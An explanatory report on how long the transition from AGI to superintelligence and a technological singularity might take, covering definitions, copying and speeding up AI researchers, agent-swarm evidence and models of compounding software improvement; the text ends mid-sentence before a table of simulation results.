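# How long from artificial general intelligence to superintelligence and to a technological singularity

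## What do AGI, superintelligence and singularity mean, and what interval is being measured?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches capable humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence (ASI) is an AI system that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive domains. A technological singularity is a change in the wider world so fast or deep that past patterns no longer help predict what follows.

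Two intervals start at AGI. The time from AGI to superintelligence, which researchers call takeoff, ends when a superintelligent system exists, perhaps in a single data centre. The time from AGI to a technological singularity ends only when economies, sciences or ways of life have changed, which may take building and testing as well as thinking. People often quote a figure for one interval as if it were for the other, and published figures run from hours to decades. Much of that spread reflects disagreement about how AI systems would improve, but some of it comes only from different choices of start and end points.

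Forecasts of AGI itself have the same problem. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, found that some forecasters predict a technical capability, others its use in the economy, and others the transformation of society. It concluded that definitions explain only part of the disagreement, since people with similar training who look at the same data still reach very different views.

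### Where AGI begins

One of the lowest bars in use comes from Metaculus, a website on which volunteers forecast future events. Its "weak AGI" is a system that passes four tests, each of which a typical college-educated person could pass. *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?* lists them:

- a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, in which judges must come to take the human for the machine
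- a score of 90% or more on a version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of multiple-choice questions that call for knowledge of the world
- a 75th-percentile score on the mathematics section of the SAT, the US college admission exam, working from images of the pages
- exploring all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* with less than 100 hours of play

None of the four tests involves holding down a job or doing AI research, so a system could pass them all and be useless for building its successor. In another Metaculus question, *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be*, casens (2021) asked the site's users how long the first superintelligent AI would take to follow weak AGI. Any answer therefore has to include whatever time human-led research takes to get from a system that passes the four tests to one that can take part in the research.

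Other definitions are based on the work a system can do. Sarma and colleagues define AGI as systems that can perform most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of domains. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey of AI experts from 2012 and 2013 that used a similar threshold, "high-level machine intelligence", defined as a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Müller and Bostrom avoided the phrase "human-level" because they expected respondents to resist it, but one expert replied that he could not say what a typical human is. They later thought they should perhaps have specified whether "most" meant most professions on a list or the professions in which most people work.

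Strict definitions of AGI require it to outperform top professionals at every job that is not mainly physical. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, calls its milestone of this kind Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI). Zvi Mowshowitz, on his blog thezvi, describes it as AI that could automate all white-collar work. The AI Futures Project also tracks a narrower milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which does the work of the best human AI researchers, faster and in many copies. An SAR might be poor at law or teaching and so not meet the strict definition of AGI.

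The narrower milestone may be the one that matters for takeoff. In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, part of *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that automating AI research is enough to set off rapid progress. Researchers at AI laboratories can do their jobs entirely on a computer, so slow progress in robotics or laboratory biology would not hold the process back. If he is right, the process that produces superintelligence could begin well before anyone has built a strict AGI, and an interval measured from strict AGI would leave out its early part.

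The wording of a question can shift forecasts by decades. Sarma and colleagues cite a large survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which requires employers to adopt the machines.

### Where superintelligence begins

The best-known definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Müller and Bostrom quote it as describing an intellect that "greatly" outdoes human thinking "in virtually all domains of interest". People could disagree about whether a system meets this definition, because "greatly" and "virtually all" are imprecise. Bostrom treated human-level machine intelligence as a stage on the way to superintelligence, and he thought progress might not even slow down there.

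The book also defines a much higher level, "strong superintelligence", which *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* quotes as "a level of intelligence vastly greater than contemporary humanity's combined intellectual wherewithal". A machine that outclasses every individual scientist meets the ordinary definition, but it must outclass all of humanity working together to meet the strong one. *Superintelligence 6*, a summary of the book's fourth chapter for an online reading group, lists the stages in the order Bostrom expects them: human level, a "crossover" after which the AI itself supplies most of the inputs to its further improvement, a single system as capable as all of human civilisation, and finally strong superintelligence. Two people who agree on the date of every stage can still report very different takeoff lengths if one measures to a point soon after the crossover and the other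 measures to strong superintelligence.

Some common usage sets the bar lower than Bostrom's ordinary definition. In their survey, Müller and Bostrom asked about machines that greatly surpass every human in *most* professions, which allows far more exceptions than "virtually all domains". Mowshowitz says superintelligence in current debates typically means AI that can do approximately all things better than you can, without requiring that it be greatly better, and at one point he counts both SAR and TED-AI as forms of superintelligence. So a machine that meets one person's strict definition of AGI can already meet another person's definition of superintelligence. Taking a strict definition of AGI from one source and a loose definition of superintelligence from another can therefore reduce the takeoff time to zero, purely because of the definitions chosen.

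Bostrom also described three forms that a superintelligence could take. *Superintelligence 5*, from the same reading group, summarises them:

- A *speed* superintelligence does what a human mind can do, only much faster.
- A *collective* superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that work together. It is strongest on problems that split into parts, and it improves when it gains members or better organisation.
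- A *quality* superintelligence can carry out intellectual tasks that are beyond humans in practice, much as humans can do things that other animals cannot. It need not be quicker than a person at ordinary work.

These forms are good at different things. The reading group's organiser gives the example of searching for a fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching in parallel would finish only a bit sooner than one. Bostrom thinks each form could eventually build the others, so all of them could achieve the same things in the end, even though they differ in what they can do directly.

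Takeoff may be much shorter if it is measured to the first superintelligence of any form rather than to the first quality superintelligence. An AGI could in principle become a speed superintelligence by running on faster hardware, or part of a collective superintelligence by being copied, without any single copy becoming cleverer. A quality superintelligence requires better thinking, and someone or something has to discover how to produce that.

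### Three meanings of "singularity"

Bostrom avoided the word "singularity" because he thought writers had used it "confusedly in many disparate senses" and it had picked up utopian overtones. Three quite different senses are relevant to how long the transition takes.

The oldest meaning of "singularity" is the end of predictability. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about technological progress, which seemed to be accelerating towards some "essential singularity" beyond which human affairs as we know them could not continue. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, tied the idea to machines in a 1993 essay, arguing that once intelligence greater than human exists, the old models of the future would have to be discarded. The definition of a technological singularity given at the start of this report belongs to this tradition.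 Such a singularity is hard to date because predictability depends on who is predicting, with what model and how far ahead. An economist's forecasts might fail several years before a physicist's. To measure an interval that ends in a singularity, people need an observable proxy, such as the first year in which the world economy doubles.

The second meaning, an intelligence explosion, comes from the mathematician I. J. Good. In a 1965 argument that Bostrom reprints, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design machines better than itself. Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

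Good's argument starts from a machine that is already superintelligent by Bostrom's ordinary definition. The explosion he described therefore comes after superintelligence and, strictly read, has no bearing on how long an AGI would take to get there. Applying his reasoning to takeoff requires a different first premise, that a machine at roughly the human level can already create something a little more capable, which then does the same again. Müller and Bostrom present the idea in that form. The premise is plausible, since humans already design AI systems, but it supports an explosion less strongly than Good's does because a human-level designer may improve on itself only slowly.

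Good also gives no timescale. His premises imply that a better machine is possible, but not whether the next design would take an afternoon or a decade. He writes that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow, without showing that the improvements would come quickly.

In the third, mathematical meaning, a singularity is a point at which a quantity goes to infinity in finite time. A quantity that doubles at regular intervals grows exponentially, so it eventually passes any given level but is never infinite. If instead the first doubling takes ten years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into twenty years, and the model has a singularity at year twenty. Whether AI progress could follow such a curve for a while depends on how much each improvement helps with the next one. No real quantity reaches infinity, so the model must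 stop being accurate by year twenty.

Writers switch between these meanings, though none of them implies the others. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Bostrom cites, estimates that the world economy doubled every 224,000 years in hunter-gatherer societies, every 909 years in farming societies and every 6.3 years in industrial ones. Another jump of the same size would bring the doubling time to about two weeks. That would surely count as a singularity in von Neumann's sense, but growth in each of these periods is exponential, so output never becomes infinite in a finite time. Conversely, a model of software efficiency could contain a mathematical singularity while the world outside the data centre changed little.

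### Slow, moderate and fast takeoff

Bostrom sorted takeoffs by how long they last. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. These classes don't clearly cover a takeoff of a few weeks. He chose them based on what people could do in the time available. Over decades, institutions such as governments can react, and engineers can test each slightly more powerful system before they build the next. Over hours, people can do little beyond what they prepared in advance.

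*Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* says that Bostrom measures takeoff from roughly human-level AI to strong superintelligence. This wide range makes a "fast" takeoff in his sense a more extreme claim than the word suggests, because a machine would have to go from matching a person to vastly exceeding humanity as a whole within days. Someone who expects an AI to pass the best individual scientists within a week of AGI, and humanity as a whole two years later, expects a moderate takeoff by his definition.

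Other writers use the same adjectives differently. *AI takeoff*, an entry in the wiki of the forum LessWrong, defines a "hard" takeoff as one that lasts minutes, days or months, so a three-month transition is hard by that definition but moderate in Bostrom's scheme. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. His definition uses neither AGI nor superintelligence as a milestone. Hanson, whom people often place on the slow side, thinks that AI could make the economy double in a matter of months, but he rejects the idea that one project would race ahead of everyone else. Saying only that an expert "believes in slow takeoff" therefore gives little information about the number of years that expert has in mind.

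### How uneven abilities distort the interval

All of these ways of measuring the interval assume that an AI system has a single overall level of ability, which equals the human level at some moment. Tobias Baumann, another writer on takeoff, has objected that AI is likely to pass humans in some domains well before others, so no such moment exists. Accepting this objection would greatly change the measured length of takeoff.

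Suppose that cognitive work divides into twenty kinds of task, and that on each kind AI takes two years to go from matching capable humans to greatly exceeding the best of them. AI reaches the human level on nineteen kinds in 2027 and on the last (judging which long projects are worth starting, say) in 2029. Someone who defines AGI as matching humans on all twenty will date it to 2029. But by then AI greatly exceeds the best humans on nineteen of the twenty, which is a fair reading of "virtually all", so superintelligence arrives in the same year as AGI and takeoff takes no time. If AI doesn't reach the human level on the last kind until 2031, superintelligence arrives two years before AGI.

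In both versions, every ability improves at the same steady pace. The interval vanishes because the definition of superintelligence allows one exception and the definition of AGI allows none. If both definitions allow one exception, AGI arrives in 2027 and superintelligence in 2029, so takeoff lasts two years, which matches the pace the example started from.

Readers of Bostrom's book noticed the effect early on, in the comments under *Superintelligence 6*. One asked why a human-level AI that could read extremely fast would not have read most of the internet already, on its way to the human level, and concluded that developers would have used up such easy gains before AGI, leaving less room for a leap afterwards. Another pointed out that if a machine's speed and knowledge are already far beyond the human level when the quality of its thinking reaches that level, the machine is superhuman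 from that moment. Both can be true, because the gains happen before the date that people label AGI and so are not counted in the interval. A takeoff of a few weeks from strict AGI would then be compatible with quite gradual progress, and would not on its own be evidence of an intelligence explosion.

One remedy is to measure across a range of tasks instead of using a single threshold. A report from the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy measures the time from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it could readily automate 100%. Uneven abilities lengthen this interval, but they would shorten the interval from strict AGI to superintelligence. A system able to do 100% of cognitive tasks is a strict AGI, or close to it, so "takeoff" in this sense ends about where takeoff from strict AGI begins, and the two lengths cannot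 be compared.

### One history, four answers

A hypothetical timeline shows how much the choice of definitions alone can change the measured intervals. Suppose a system passes the tests for weak AGI in 2027. In 2029, another system outperforms top professionals at every job that is not mainly physical, and so counts as strict AGI. Superintelligence follows in 2030. In 2036, the world economy doubles within a year for the first time, which people take as the mark of a technological singularity.

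| Clock starts at | Years to superintelligence (2030) | Years to singularity (2036) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak AGI (2027) | 3 | 9 |
| Strict AGI (2029) | 1 | 7 |

People could correctly describe this one sequence of events as taking one, three, seven or nine years "from AGI", depending on where they start and stop counting. The starting point matters most for the shorter interval. Choosing the earlier one triples the time to superintelligence, from one year to three, but adds less than a third to the time to the singularity, from seven years to nine. The longer interval depends more on how long the world takes to change once superintelligence exists, which is six years in this history. Aschenbrenner expects events in the same order, with superintelligence first, then a solution to robotics and leaps in other sciences within years, and then an industrial explosion.

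The answer also depends on what "singularity" means. If it means Good's intelligence explosion, and a burst of self-improvement carried AI from strict AGI to superintelligence, then the singularity happened around 2029 or 2030 and the second column becomes the same as the first. If it means a point where growth becomes infinite, the history contains no singularity, because an economy that doubles in a year is still growing at a finite rate.

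## What do copying an AGI and running it faster achieve?

The simplest ways to get more out of an AGI are to run more copies, run each copy faster, keep them working through the night and let them share what they learn. None of this requires new ideas. Human institutions can't do much of it, since training one more expert takes decades. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* that a computer can copy an AI system's memory along with its code, so each new copy starts with everything the original has learned. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expected laboratories to teach one automated researcher how they work and then copy it, whereas 100 million human hires would each have to be trained.

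Copying an AGI or running it faster increases only the amount of thinking done in a day. How far this can take AI beyond human level depends on hardware and on how well research can be divided among many workers.

### How many copies the hardware allows

Copying a model means copying its weights, the numbers it learned in training. A terabyte of weights (8 × 10¹² bits) takes about 80 seconds to send over a link that carries 100 gigabits a second. If every machine that has the weights keeps sending them to new machines, the number of copies doubles every 80 seconds and reaches a million in under half an hour. Congestion and start-up delays would slow this down in a real data centre, but it would probably take hours rather than months.

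Running the copies takes far more hardware than storing them, because a copy needs computing power for every token (a word or piece of a word) it writes. The number of copies that can run at once equals the usable computing power divided by the power each copy needs. For example, a million accelerators (the specialised chips that run AI models), each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second but achieving 10% of that in practice, would together supply 10²⁰ operations a second. A copy that needs 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token and writes 100 tokens a second uses 2 × 10¹³ operations a second, so the chips could run 5 million copies.

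These inputs are illustrative. The figure for operations per token fits a model that uses about 100 billion of its weights for each token, and the largest models may use many more. *my picture of the present in ai*, a discussion on LessWrong, gives a speculative estimate of 1.2 trillion for the biggest recent models. The same chips would run about 420,000 copies of a model that size. The laboratory also needs chips for customers, training and experiments. In *Takeoff Forecast*, an earlier model from the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) gave automated coders 5% of a company's computing budget. A 5% share would cut the 5 million copies to 250,000.

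Even the lower figures are well above what laboratories have described so far. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that a swarm, a large group of AI agents working together, had solved a famous mathematical problem about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. The swarm had around 10,000 agents and ran for 88 hours, according to Naam's *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*. Five million copies would be 500 times as many.

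### Higher speed and shared experience

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. Extra chips can therefore speed up a single copy only to a point, and some of their capacity is wasted. Operators can still run fewer copies to make each one faster. Aschenbrenner estimated that the chips available in 2027 could do the thinking of perhaps 100 million human researchers, and that running only a million copies would raise the speed of each from about 5 to about 100 times human speed. Customers can already make a similar tradeoff. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI #188* that OpenAI's new Ultrafast mode offers more speed at a higher price.

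It is hard to say how fast a copy is compared with a person. Aschenbrenner assumed that people think at roughly 100 tokens a minute. On that basis, a copy writing 100 tokens a second is 60 times as fast as a person, and 5 million copies do the thinking of 300 million people. This probably overstates the copies' speed, because a model may write thousands of tokens to reach a conclusion that an expert sees at a glance. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted on the economist Noah Smith's blog Noahpinion, gives a lower estimate of about ten times human speed for today's AI systems. They can also work all 168 hours of the week, compared with a person's standard 40, which multiplies output by about four more. Patel arrives at roughly 50 times as much work per calendar week.

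The benefit of shared knowledge is harder to quantify. Genewein and colleagues describe two ways to share it. Identical copies can pool the weight updates computed from each copy's experience, so that all of them learn from what any of them did. Or a laboratory can train one specialist on many lifetimes of recorded experience and then run as many copies of it as it needs. They caution that watching a record of someone else's decisions is not always enough to learn to make good ones.

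### Why a thousand times the researchers give less than a thousand times the progress

Among five million copies, some would pursue the same idea at the same time, and others would settle for weak ideas because their colleagues had taken the good ones. Economists describe this wasted effort with an exponent, λ (lambda), called the "stepping on toes" parameter. Multiplying the number of researchers by N multiplies the rate of progress by N to the power λ. No effort is wasted if λ is 1, but if it is 0.4, a thousand times as many researchers make progress only about 16 times as fast.

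| λ | Progress with 1,000 times the researchers | Progress with 1,000,000 times the researchers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 16 times | 250 times |
| 0.5 | 32 times | 1,000 times |
| 0.7 | 126 times | 16,000 times |
| 1 | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times |

Nobody knows the right value of the exponent λ for a laboratory full of AGIs, and published models differ widely. Naam reports that Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson assume twice as many researchers produce twice as many papers, a λ of 1. Alan Chan and colleagues assume that doubling research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast. This implies a λ of nearly 1.4, at which a thousand times as many researchers would make progress almost 14,000 times as fast. Aschenbrenner thought a million times more research effort would make progress about 10 times as fast, an exponent of only 0.17, though he attributed this more to a shortage of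 computing power for experiments than to duplicated work.

Aschenbrenner also reported an objection from his friend James Bradbury, which he considered perhaps the most compelling he had heard. Bradbury asked why, if extra researchers speed up progress so much, the tens of thousands of academics in machine learning contribute so little to progress at the leading laboratories. Part of the answer may be that academics lack the laboratories' internal knowledge, which copies of an in-house system would have. But academics also lack the laboratories' hardware, which a million copies would have to share.

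It isn't clear whether copies would waste less effort than people or more. They could coordinate better by sharing everything they know, but identical minds given the same evidence are likely to have the same idea.

The exponent λ applies to the number of researchers, not their speed. A researcher who thinks ten times as fast does ten times the work without duplicating anyone else's. Suppose λ is 0.4 and a laboratory can increase its research effort a thousandfold. If it does this entirely by adding researchers, progress becomes 16 times as fast. If it runs ten times as many researchers at a hundred times the speed, progress becomes about 250 times as fast, provided the researchers never have to wait for anything.

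### Work that cannot be sped up

They usually do have to wait. Under Amdahl's law, if a fraction f of a job's original time is fixed and the rest goes s times faster, the whole job goes 1/(f + (1 − f)/s) times faster. With 10% fixed, speeding up the rest tenfold makes the whole job 5.3 times faster, and speeding it up a hundredfold makes it 9.2 times faster. Even a millionfold speed-up of the rest makes the whole job just under 10 times faster, because the fixed tenth takes as long as before.

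Kokotajlo and Lifland also forecast that research would speed up much less than coding. They imagined a "superhuman coder", an AI that a company can run in 30 times as many copies as it has human researchers, with each copy finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best programmer. They guessed that this would make coding about 100 times faster but research as a whole only about 5 times faster, since people would still wait for experiments to run, discuss the results and decide what to try next. In Amdahl's formula, those two numbers correspond to a fixed share of about 19%. Kokotajlo and Lifland said that the forecast relied substantially on intuition, and they have since replaced the model. The figure of 5 deserves little weight, but a large gap between the two speed-ups is very plausible.

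Amdahl's law assumes that the job never changes, but researchers with unlimited free labour would plan their experiments differently. Aschenbrenner suggested that just avoiding bugs and running only the most informative experiments could cut the computing power needed for most projects by a factor of 3 to 10, and colleagues at AI laboratories agreed with him. These savings would shrink the part of the work that the formula treats as fixed. An AGI could also take over the discussions and decisions that the superhuman coder leaves to people, so most of the remaining delay would come from the hardware.

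### How well swarms performed in 2026

Laboratories now run enough agents together to test some of these ideas, although none of the agents is AGI. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* describes results that Anthropic published with its model Claude Opus 5.5. Going from one agent to ten brought the biggest improvement, and adding more helped much less. With two hours to work, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30, but the smaller groups caught up when they had more time, so the extra agents mostly made the work on those tasks faster.

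The Navier–Stokes result is weaker evidence for swarms than it first appears. Noam Brown, who works on multi-agent AI at OpenAI, gave less than 10% of the credit to using many agents and most of it to the strength of the underlying model. He also said he had no evidence that the problem needed 10,000 agents. A group of 1,000 might have done nearly as well, but OpenAI hadn't tried the comparison because runs of this size are so expensive.

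Naam, a futurist and science fiction author, concludes from evidence of this kind that extra agents solve many problems sooner but do little to bring harder problems within reach. In his reading, the clearest data on large teams show logarithmic returns or worse. With logarithmic returns, going from 100 agents to 1,000 helps only as much as going from 10 to 100. He concedes that there are few experiments and that the pattern could change.

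Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, is more optimistic about a slightly different question, which is how much sooner a group finishes its work. Understanding AI reports his estimate that λ, which describes this speedup, is between 0.5 and 0.7 for swarms of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, about the same as for human teams. The two views are compatible because Naam is mainly concerned with how hard a problem the group can solve at all.

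Some newer evidence contradicts Naam. Researchers at Microsoft Research and UC Berkeley found that teams of agents scored higher than single agents on certain benchmarks, even when the single agents had plenty of time, and that only a team could finish one of the tasks. Teams helped most on long tasks where the agents could check their progress along the way, and much AI research is like this. So far there are only a handful of examples.

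Understanding AI also argues that speed and capability are hard to separate in AI research, because a swarm that runs experiments faster helps to produce a smarter successor sooner, even if the swarm itself doesn't become smarter. Brown didn't expect this to speed up AI research a hundredfold any time soon, though he didn't rule out a threefold gain. Smith, who published Naam's essay on his blog, doubted that the dispute matters much while the underlying models keep improving so quickly.

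Agents may also waste less effort as laboratories train them to cooperate. In *Questions about the Future of AI*, Patel asked in 2025 how much less effective agents would be when they split up a problem, since no single agent then sees the whole of it. Brown said that earlier reasoning models had learned to reason alone, and that messages from other agents disrupted their reasoning. OpenAI now trains some models in groups. Ethan Mollick, who teaches management, had expected that people would need to design organisations for AI agents carefully. In One Useful Thing's *The Dot and the Swarm*, he says he was wrong, because the models have learned to organise the work themselves.

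Too many agents can still make a group worse. Researchers at NTT Research and Harvard had agents play a "Flag Game", in which each agent sees one part of a national flag and the group must agree on the country. Bug's *Može li biti previše AI agenata?* reports that groups of 16 did best. Smaller groups saw too little of the flag, while larger ones split into camps whose members kept confirming each other's guesses. A guessing game is very different from research, but another finding from the same project applies directly to copies of an AGI, which would form a team built from a single model. According to destinationCRM's *How Many AI Agents Are Too Many?*, such teams did worse than teams that mixed different AI models.

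Copies also inherit the original's weaknesses. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes a test in which Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished research papers, six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions, and the papers' authors scored the results 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents judged poorly what was worth publishing and showed little imagination when a research design turned out to be flawed. A thousand more copies would have supplied more engineering, which the projects didn't lack. An AGI would by definition not have these weaknesses, so the result is better evidence about present swarms than about future ones.

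### Do millions of copies already count as a superintelligence?

If many copies of an AGI can together amount to a superintelligence, takeoff could end within days of AGI, as soon as enough copies are running. Bostrom's category of collective superintelligence allows for this in principle. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026) pursues a similar idea and argues that AI developers should learn from a century of research on how team size, hierarchy and division of labour affect the performance of human groups. The network scientist Petter Holme is less convinced. In *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future* (2026), he complains that leading scientific outlets like to promote the AI industry's story of an imminent collective superintelligence.

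Genewein and colleagues judge whether a system is a superintelligence by its performance, and they accept that it may consist of millions of copies. It must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and it should need at most about a tenth of the time. Whether copies could do this depends heavily on how capable the copied system is. By their definition, an AGI is only as capable as a median human on most cognitive tasks, and five million median humans might never do what a small team of specialists can. Copies of a system at the level of top experts would have a much better chance.

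The argument against treating more copies as greater intelligence is that some problems can't be divided among them. Five million average chess players can't combine to play one game at a grandmaster's level, even though they can play five million games at once. Naam makes a related point about the "country of geniuses in a datacenter" imagined by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. That scenario assumes each mind is already more capable than a Nobel Prize winner across many fields, so it doesn't show that numbers alone would produce such intelligence.

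If an AGI only matches capable humans, the sceptics seem to have the better case. Copies of it could beat any human organisation at work that splits into parts, such as checking all the world's open-source software for bugs. But superintelligence requires greatly exceeding the best humans in nearly all domains, and in many of them the hard part is a single insight or judgement. The case for counting the copies as superintelligence becomes much stronger if the AGI already equals the top expert in every field.

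### How large the jump is

Loading the weights takes minutes, and getting a large service running and checked might take hours or days. After that, the hardware limits the number of copies until the owner buys more chips. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.5 a year and spending on hardware by about 2.5, which together would allow 3.75 times as many copies each year. With λ at 0.4, that makes research only 1.7 times as fast after a year, while the initial thousandfold increase in researchers makes it 16 times as fast.

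Even the initial jump may be smaller than such comparisons suggest. Aschenbrenner compared 100 million automated researchers with the few hundred people at a leading laboratory, but no laboratory will go from one to the other overnight. Before it has an AGI, it will already be running huge numbers of copies of a slightly weaker model on the same chips.

The gain from AGI then depends on the work that the weaker model couldn't do. Suppose the weaker model made 90% of research a hundred times faster and left the other 10% to people. By Amdahl's law, research overall would be about nine times faster. If an AGI then does the last 10% a hundred times faster too, the overall speedup rises to a hundred, an elevenfold jump from a model that is only slightly better. Waiting for experiments would reduce this jump, perhaps by a lot. Any further speedup has to come from more hardware or better software,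 and the copies can start looking for better software straight away.

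## How fast would ordinary algorithmic improvements compound?

Suppose a laboratory fills its chips with copies of an AGI and has them improve AI software, meaning the training methods, the data and the code that runs the models. Each improvement lets the same chips do more thinking, which the copies can put into the next improvement. But researchers tend to find the easiest ideas first. Progress speeds up only if the amount of thinking grows fast enough to make up for the remaining ideas being harder to find.

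### The standard model

The usual way to describe this mathematically comes from the economist Charles Jones, who published it in 1995 as a model of technology in general. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows how researchers have adapted it to AI. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning the number of AGI researchers that one unit of computing power can run. A laboratory with computing power C then has C × A researchers, and A improves at the rate

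dA/dt = k × (C × A)^λ × A^(1 − β)

where k is a constant. The exponent λ again describes how much effort researchers waste by duplicating each other's work. The new exponent, β, measures how much harder ideas become to find. If β is 0, a fixed research effort improves the software by the same percentage every year. If β is 0.4, the same effort gives only about three-quarters as large a percentage gain after each doubling of A.

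Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, k × C^λ × A^(λ − β). If C stays fixed and A doubles, the larger workforce multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, while the greater difficulty of finding new ideas divides it by 2^β. The growth rate therefore rises if λ is greater than β and falls if λ is smaller. If they are equal, the growth rate stays constant and A grows exponentially.

Researchers often express this as a ratio, r = λ/β, which is the number of doublings of software efficiency produced by each doubling of cumulative research effort. Progress accelerates if r is above 1. Ord instead uses r for the exponent of A after the two powers of A in the equation are combined, which is 1 + λ − β. Both quantities exceed 1 exactly when λ exceeds β, but their values can otherwise differ. From here on, r means the ratio λ/β.

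Suppose, for example, that λ = 0.6, β = 0.4, computing power stays fixed and the first doubling of A takes 60 days. Each later doubling takes 2^(β − λ), or 0.87, times as long as the one before. The second takes 52 days, the third about 45 and the tenth 17. Ten doublings take about 348 days and make the software 1,024 times as efficient.

| λ | β | r | 1 + λ − β | Each doubling, compared with the last | Ten doublings |
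| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.87 times as long | 348 days |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | equally long | 600 days |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.8 | 1.15 times as long | 1,210 days |

In the last row, progress slows throughout, yet the software still becomes a thousand times as efficient in a little over three years. So although an r below 1 rules out a runaway process, takeoff could still be fairly quick.

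The length of the first doubling can matter even more than r, because the total time is proportional to it. To fit ten doublings into three days with λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, the first would have to take about 12 hours. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses an estimate that AI training became three times as efficient each year, or one doubling every 230 days. If A has improved at about the same pace, research would have to go almost four times as fast as it has for a first doubling of 60 days, and more than 400 times as fast for one of 12 hours. With λ at 0.6, even a thousand times as many researchers would make it only 63 times as fast, unless they also thought faster.

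When r is above 1, the model contains a mathematical singularity. In the example with r at 1.5, infinitely many doublings fit into about 464 days. Ord shows that the singularity depends on the form of the equation. If A grew at the rate A × log A, it would eventually outpace every exponential but remain finite on every date.

He also points out that, because A measures efficiency, the model describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour but leaves out any increase in how clever each AI is. The copies could work on making themselves cleverer, and would presumably do so whenever that helped more than improving efficiency, so he regards the model as something of a lower bound.

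### How large is r?

Most estimates of r start from how quickly human researchers have improved AI software in the past. The research organisation Forethought has published one of the most detailed. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) starts from an estimate by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. Epoch found that in computer vision, training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of the number of researchers. Forethought then adjusts this figure five times:

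- Efficient training makes models more capable as well as cheaper. Counting this doubles r to about 2.8.
- Laboratories also improve models after the main training run, for example by fine-tuning them. This raises r to about 4.
- Human researchers had more computing power for experiments every year, and the copies would not. This lowers r to about 3.
- Some past progress came from finding methods that suited each new, larger scale of hardware. OpenAI measured progress in a way that leaves this out and found a doubling time of 16 months, against Epoch's 9. This lowers r to about 1.7.
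- Returns will probably get worse as software approaches its limits. Allowing for this up to 2030 lowers r to about 1.2.

The final figure is so close to 1 that any of these adjustments could change the answer. For instance, the factor of 2 in the first adjustment is a compromise between small machine-learning experiments, which suggest 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggest 2.5. Using 1.7 with the other steps unchanged lowers r to about 1.02. Because the uncertainty is large, Forethought uses a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for r, which gives about a 60% chance that progress accelerates at first.

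Forethought's r also differs slightly from λ/β, because research takes both thinking and experiments. Forethought multiplies λ by α, the share of software progress that comes from thinking, which it assumes is half. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.25, r is 0.6 × 0.5 / 0.25, or 1.2. Each doubling then takes 97% as long as the one before, so progress accelerates much more gently than in the worked example.

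### Years of progress in a single year

Forethought put these numbers into a simulation. It begins when a company can replace each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. Computing power stays fixed after that.

One important input is how much this workforce initially speeds up software progress. In Forethought's equations, having 30 times as many researchers makes progress 2.8 times as fast, and having them think 30 times faster multiplies that by 5.5, for a total speedup of about 15 times. Estimates based on surveys of AI researchers ranged from 10 to 28 times. Forethought chose a lower median estimate of 8, with a range from 2 to 32, partly because weaker AI systems might already have found many of the easy improvements.

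Another input is how much better software can get before it reaches its limits. Forethought estimates that a human learns over a lifetime with about 10²⁴ operations, and assumes that training the first system able to automate AI research takes about 10²⁸. Matching human learning would therefore make training about 10,000 times as efficient. Better data and better learning algorithms might then add another four to ten powers of ten, though Forethought says this involves a fair amount of guesswork. In total, software could improve by 6 to 16 powers of ten. Since the effective computing power behind AI (hardware multiplied by software efficiency) has recently grown about tenfold a year, this equals 6 to 16 years of progress at that rate. In the simulation, r falls with each doubling and reaches zero at the limit.

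Running the simulation many times with different inputs gave these probabilities:

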